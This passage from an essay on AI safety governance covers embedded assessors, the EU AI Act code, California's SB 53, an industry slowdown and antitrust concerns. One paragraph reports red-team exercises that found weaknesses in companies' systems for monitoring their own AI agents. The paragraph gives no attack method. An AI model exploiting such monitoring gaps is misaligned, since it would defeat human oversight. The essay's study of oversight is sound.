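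None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a release. OpenAI's arrangement comes closest, because Transluce's full, unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI has said since 2024 can delay a launch. At Anthropic, METR depends on publicity and persuasion. After finding the case in the February risk report inadequate, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed. A changed launch would be much stronger evidence than a revised document that the company acts on findings.

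### What the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI could end these arrangements, but the European Union's AI Act is legally binding. It requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. From August 2026 the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the Act still applies to both.

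That chapter comes closest to requiring foresight exercises. Signatories must look for systemic risks through a structured process, and must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must then develop a suitable number of suitably detailed scenarios for each risk they identify. They send their analysis to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can read the scenarios even if the public never sees them.

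Signatories also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, giving risk assessors enough independence, checking through anonymous surveys that people are comfortable raising concerns, and telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy. These measures address staff silence more directly than most safety policies do, although survey results are easier to improve than decisions about launches. A company could also meet the code's scenario requirement by writing detailed stories about terrorists and hackers, and never write one in which its own executives ignore a test.

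California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its strictest duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe the role outside evaluators played. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. Those summaries are exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law. If a company redacts something from a published document, it must explain why as far as it can and keep the full text for five years, which makes it harder to discard an awkward finding.

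The law turns a company's own promise into a legal duty, which has the unfortunate side effect of favouring vague promises. A developer that promises to delay a launch after an ambiguous test can break the law by not delaying, but it could hardly do so if it had promised only to "consider appropriate measures". The penalty is also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company covered by the strictest duties, and in the earlier example it would make almost no difference to the cost of waiting.

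SB 53's protection for whistleblowers may matter more. Developers can't punish covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, either to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors at least once a quarter, so that warnings reach people who can act on them. But the protection covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a problem may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of illegal conduct.

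The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The accord covers companies that have not announced embedded assessors, and its deadline lets anyone check whether they have kept their word. But breaking the accord has no automatic consequence, unlike failing a bank stress test, and auditors hired before the standards exist may have little to audit against.

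Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded assessors, including their funding, access and independence. A law that guaranteed access would answer part of Gyges' objection, since a company could no longer remove an assessor it disliked.

### Waiting together

Beta Co's managers avoided facing a danger because they saw no workable alternative, and an AI company that expects to lose its customers if it waits may not see one either. An agreement to wait together would give companies an alternative that none of them can create alone.

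On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signing together let them voice the danger in public without any one of them having to go first. They presumably believe in the danger, but they asked a government to act because their employers could not easily do so alone.

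Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November he outlined a law for the leading developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and assessors inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would suit foresight exercises, because a nine-day safety test would no longer compete with a launch date.

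David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The worry is reasonable, because a compliance cost of £50 million a year would be 0.5% of revenue for a company that earns £10 billion but 50% for one that earns £100 million. A slowdown could also preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it begins. Supporters can answer that the plan is for frontier developers, so small firms could be exempt, and that companies seeking an easy life don't usually ask for a government that can block their training runs. Both sides may be right about different people's motives, but the details of the law would matter more.

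A private agreement has legal problems too. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. In the earlier example, waiting together costs each company £900 million less than waiting alone. That saving might make the arrangement work, but it might also make customers suspect a cartel. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law like the one Amodei outlined would largely avoid the problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement don't need to agree with one another.

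Someone also has to check that every company is waiting. If a company could gain £600 million by releasing while its rival waited, but only £100 million by keeping the agreement, it would be tempted to cheat unless it expected to lose more than £500 million as a result. In his September pledge, Amodei called embedded assessors "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Cotra considers the companies' claims too vague to verify and wants assessors to produce and publish far more evidence first, partly because it is legally and socially difficult for companies to learn from one another in private.

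The companies haven't agreed on what to measure either. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, to be raised only when developers can show adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

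### Does outside pressure make people more candid?

Outside pressure could also spoil the exercise. If staff know that a regulator, an assessor or a plaintiff may read their answers, they may write blander ones, and managers may prefer not to ask. TEPCO's fear of a shutdown and the falsified earthquake data at Chubu Electric show that this worry has a basis in practice. METR's June 2025 post *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* acknowledged, according to a summary by PulseAugur, that disclosure could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. The post suggested sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

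METR's reports offer mixed evidence. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR stated that, apart from those it marked, no redactions mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic's heavy redactions in November came after public alarm had grown a great deal. But that study was about the speed of Anthropic's research, which competitors would badly want to know, so its subject may explain the difference better than public pressure does.

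Outsiders have also found problems that insiders missed. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which people spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. The companies had invited the attackers, so these cases show what a willing company can learn but are weaker evidence about a reluctant one.

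Better evidence comes from other industries. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduced penalties for companies that reported their own violations. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. However, the study counted reports to a regulator, and a facility can report violations even if its staff don't feel free to question management.

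American aviation has tried something similar with individuals. Since 1976 pilots and others have been able to send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA has no power to punish them and removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish them, but generally won't penalise an unintentional violation that someone reports promptly. The scheme has collected over two million reports. Pilots evidently will describe their own errors to somebody who can't use the answers against them, though nobody knows how many of the people who reported would have spoken up without the scheme.

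An AI company could copy this by letting an assessor collect staff's answers before an exercise and publish only the assessor's conclusions. SB 53 or a similar law would attach consequences to what the company then did. No one has yet compared what AI developers' staff write in an exercise when they expect an assessor to read it with what they write when they don't. The first useful data may be a list of refusals, since Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and Apollo can report each time the company won't confirm something its employees said.
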